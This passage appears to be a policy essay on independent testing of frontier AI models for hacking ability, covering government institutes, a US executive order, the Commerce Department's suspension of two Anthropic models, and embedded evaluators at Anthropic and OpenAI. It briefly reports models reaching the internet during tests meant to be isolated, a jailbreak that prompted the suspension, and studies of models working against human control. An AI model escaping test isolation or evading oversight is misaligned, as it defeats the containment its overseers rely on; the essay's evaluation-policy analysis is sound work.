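| US agencies under the June order | Models above a secret threshold | Unconfirmed | Up to 30 days | The government, which classifies its tests |
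| METR, inside Anthropic | Internal models and tools | Unconfirmed | Ongoing | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Four groups, inside OpenAI | Selected models, some of them internal | Varies | Six weeks to four months where known | The groups, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
| Private firms such as Irregular | Early checkpoints | Reduced | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### The government institutes and private firms

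OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company was one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with the two institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory review. Just Security reported in spring 2026 that three more developers had agreed to such tests.

AISI works under the conditions best suited to measuring hacking ability. OpenAI explains that AISI ran OpenAI's models with the security filters off to see what they could do. This makes a tester less likely to mistake a refusal for inability. AISI also left the internet connected so that agents could fetch their own tools, as a real attacker would. But these conditions led to the summer's incidents at AISI. Isolating the models does not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI's models also reached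 the internet during tests at Irregular that were supposed to be cut off from it.

AISI had only four days, from November 10 to 13, to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and could have known by then that it took over the Zero Energy network in every run. Other companies found out when AISI published its results on December 1, two weeks after customers had begun using the model.

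Four days is also a short time to test a slower model. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours per run on the same network, so one copy could have finished about two runs in that time. AISI can run many copies at once, but if a model needed a week per run, no copy would have finished and the model would have looked incapable.

Developers also decide when the institutes get a model, and AISI was reportedly still without Mythos 5.1 in September.

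OpenAI chooses its private testers too. It has given outside groups early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets them use their own methods. The tests of GPT-5 included attacks on computer systems. A firm that needs the developer's permission for its next test has a reason to soften its criticism. Irregular still reported that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, so testers who depend on a developer don't always withhold unfavorable results.

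### Thirty days for the US government

President Trump signed the order on June 2. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says an NSA-led group is responsible for designing the review.

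The law firm Taft describes the procedure in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

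The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. The public may therefore wait considerably longer, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. If those partners are defenders, the review delays them too. Open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, so a full 30-day review could use up about 15% of the defenders' head start. The loss would be smaller if rivals can only begin copying a model once it is out.

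The review could give government testers the right version early enough to matter, but the public learns almost nothing from it. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it. In November, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

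The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Voluntary cooperation with American companies was unlikely to cover Chinese developers, so this gap needs a different remedy.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a model without a licensing law. On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive from the department under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models that day and restored them on July 1.

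The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need ways to establish their users' nationality.

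Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and had received only "verbal evidence" of it. The method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

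Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that a warning from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had apparently prompted the decision, and that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

If Anthropic described the evidence accurately, it was weak. A jailbreak matters for release when it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and the simplest check is to try the same request on other models. Anthropic says it confirmed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had this level of ability. But it could say only that it believed it had seen the report behind the directive, and the government may have had other evidence. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without that report. It is also unconfirmed whether the department explained why it lifted the controls.

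The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before the launch. The episode shows that a developer can cooperate with testing before release and still not know what result would lead the government to block its model.

OpenAI soon became more cautious about its own release. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because developers have seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

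The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with court review and compulsory disclosure. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without some authority from Congress, so open licensing would need such a law.

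### METR inside Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had started work. METR has six people at Anthropic, with desks, company equipment and access to internal tools.

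Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first large test of these terms came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about hacking. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but at Anthropic's request it cut most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had requested the cuts, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

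This is much better than a veto, because readers learn the conclusion and know that some of the support is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that support. Redactions can be lighter. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

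Before METR's team arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not restrain Anthropic. Gyges pointed out that Anthropic can end the arrangement, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison with banks also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Still, METR reports that one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

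Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks it would be better for the money to come from a shared fund or a government.

### Four groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. The arrangement OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type and test its monitoring. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will examine whether they work against human control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire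 will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes six weeks of work starting in early December, without pay from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the removal affected its conclusions.

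Transluce will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So if Transluce found that the internal model was much more dangerous than the public ones, it would report this to the committee but could not tell the public.

Apollo Research has a team of six and four months for its pilot of embedded evaluations at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo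 may report the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessor groups seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that no standards for such assessments exist yet. A standard called AEF-1 does cover how to report the conditions of an evaluation, and Transluce plans to use it.

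Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. It is also limited as a way to measure the danger to software, because none of the four groups has the job of finding out how well the models hack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, published in September, do include testing whether safeguards keep dangerous cybersecurity help from users. The principles also give the developer time to fix problems before publication. Even a thorough assessment under these principles could leave the measurement of underlying hacking ability to AISI, CAISI and the private firms.

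### Legal duties

European law comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not require them to use outsiders. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice agree to use independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

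The act also lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. That power was not due to begin until August 2026, which may be one reason the Commission could ask for access to Mythos in the spring but not require it. The act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own work can fall outside it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part, but it does not require them to use outsiders. These developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which the public does not automatically see.

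New York has also passed rules for such models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but it is unconfirmed whether they require an outside evaluation. These state requirements may not last, because in June members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### The case for developers' discretion

Developers have good reasons for keeping some control over testing. They know which details would help an attacker, and they can act before a government has agreed on a procedure. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview although no American law required it to. More testers also mean more chances for a leak or an accident, as the incidents at AISI and Irregular showed.

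Giving the decision to a government also has dangers. The James Madison Institute warns that any compulsory checkpoint will become a political tool for whoever controls it. The Center for American Progress, which disagrees with the institute about regulation, says that under a secret framework, for example, an administration could approve one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other. The June withdrawal shows that a government can use its power based on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

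But these reasons don't justify letting a developer decide what the public learns about its own product. A company can choose its testers, narrow their task and decline to renew the arrangement. Altman's promise had shrunk considerably within two months. The essay on Schneier on Security adds that the people who would suffer from a missed flaw in a hospital or a power grid had no say in which systems Anthropic protected first. Voluntary restraint also works only if every capable developer practises it, and Just Security argues that getting them all to do so will take regulation and negotiation, including with China.

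### Independent audits, compulsory figures and funded research

The essay proposes three remedies for different problems: independent audits under rules coordinated between countries, required publication of aggregate figures, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers.

Requiring companies to publish figures would supply the missing numbers of attempts, failures and false alarms. The main risk is that companies will count in flattering ways, for example by counting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's scanner did with curl. The rules would therefore have to define each figure. They would also have to make companies state which checkpoint and safeguards were tested, or readers would again compare different models that share a name.

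An auditor could check the published figures by reading the records of the test runs and repeating some of the runs. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A six-week audit would take up more than half of that time, and defenders might have to wait for the new model until it finished. An auditor already working inside the company could start before training ended. This is a reason to favor arrangements like METR's, if someone other than the developer paid for them.

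Paid access for researchers would help most with the specialised software that few of the first partners knew well, such as the code in insulin pumps or railway signals. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's work that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Each new group adds some risk of a leak. Suppose that each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then

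1 − 0.999ⁿ

where n is the number of organisations. It is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is invented and may be too low, since outsiders got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of the launch.

The kind of leak matters as much as how often leaks happen. Anthropic can cut off a stolen login, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of the model. Researchers should therefore work on the developer's computers or at a public institute, without receiving a copy. AISI could also run tasks written by outside specialists. This would spare a small university the cost of guarding the model, and the specialists would not have to trust the developer to run the test fairly.

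### Wider access for defenders

Vetted access does more to protect software than to measure a model, but it also produces independent accounts of what the model can do. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It planned to give priority to essential infrastructure, important open-source projects and safety testers. Reports from more users in more industries would show whether the results from Firefox or curl are typical.

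Access is currently unequal. Just Security notes that the first partners were mostly American and that schools, hospitals and utilities with little money had no comparable help. It also cites reports that the US administration resisted Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations. Mosk measured a rise in disclosures at the first companies with access, which suggests how much decisions about access can matter.

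Just Security expects many organisations to respond by moving to cloud services run by the few companies that get models early. This would improve their day-to-day protection but make more of them depend on the same suppliers. Giving foreign governments and poorer organisations early access too would reduce that dependence somewhat, but it would also create more opportunities for leaks. Maintainers who already have too many flaw reports would receive even more, so wider access without money for repairs could leave some software no safer.

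### Publishing the full results later

Testers can share their results without exposing unpatched flaws by delaying part of the publication. They would publish totals, costs and failures when the model comes out, and the flaws themselves once fixes exist. OpenAI promised in August to recommend security controls to outside groups for running its riskier tests, and such controls could also protect the unpublished results.

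Postponed publication might never happen, as may have been the case with the documents that Anthropic sealed in April. A fixed publication date would help, with an outside body rather than the developer deciding on extensions. That body could withhold details of a flaw in, for example, a pacemaker that hospitals cannot quickly update, and still publish how often the model had failed to find flaws.

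Full results published after a delay also cannot inform the decision to release the model. By the time outsiders can read them, the developer may have replaced the model, as Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 before ENISA began its tests. The totals therefore have to be published first, and someone other than the developer has to check them before the release.
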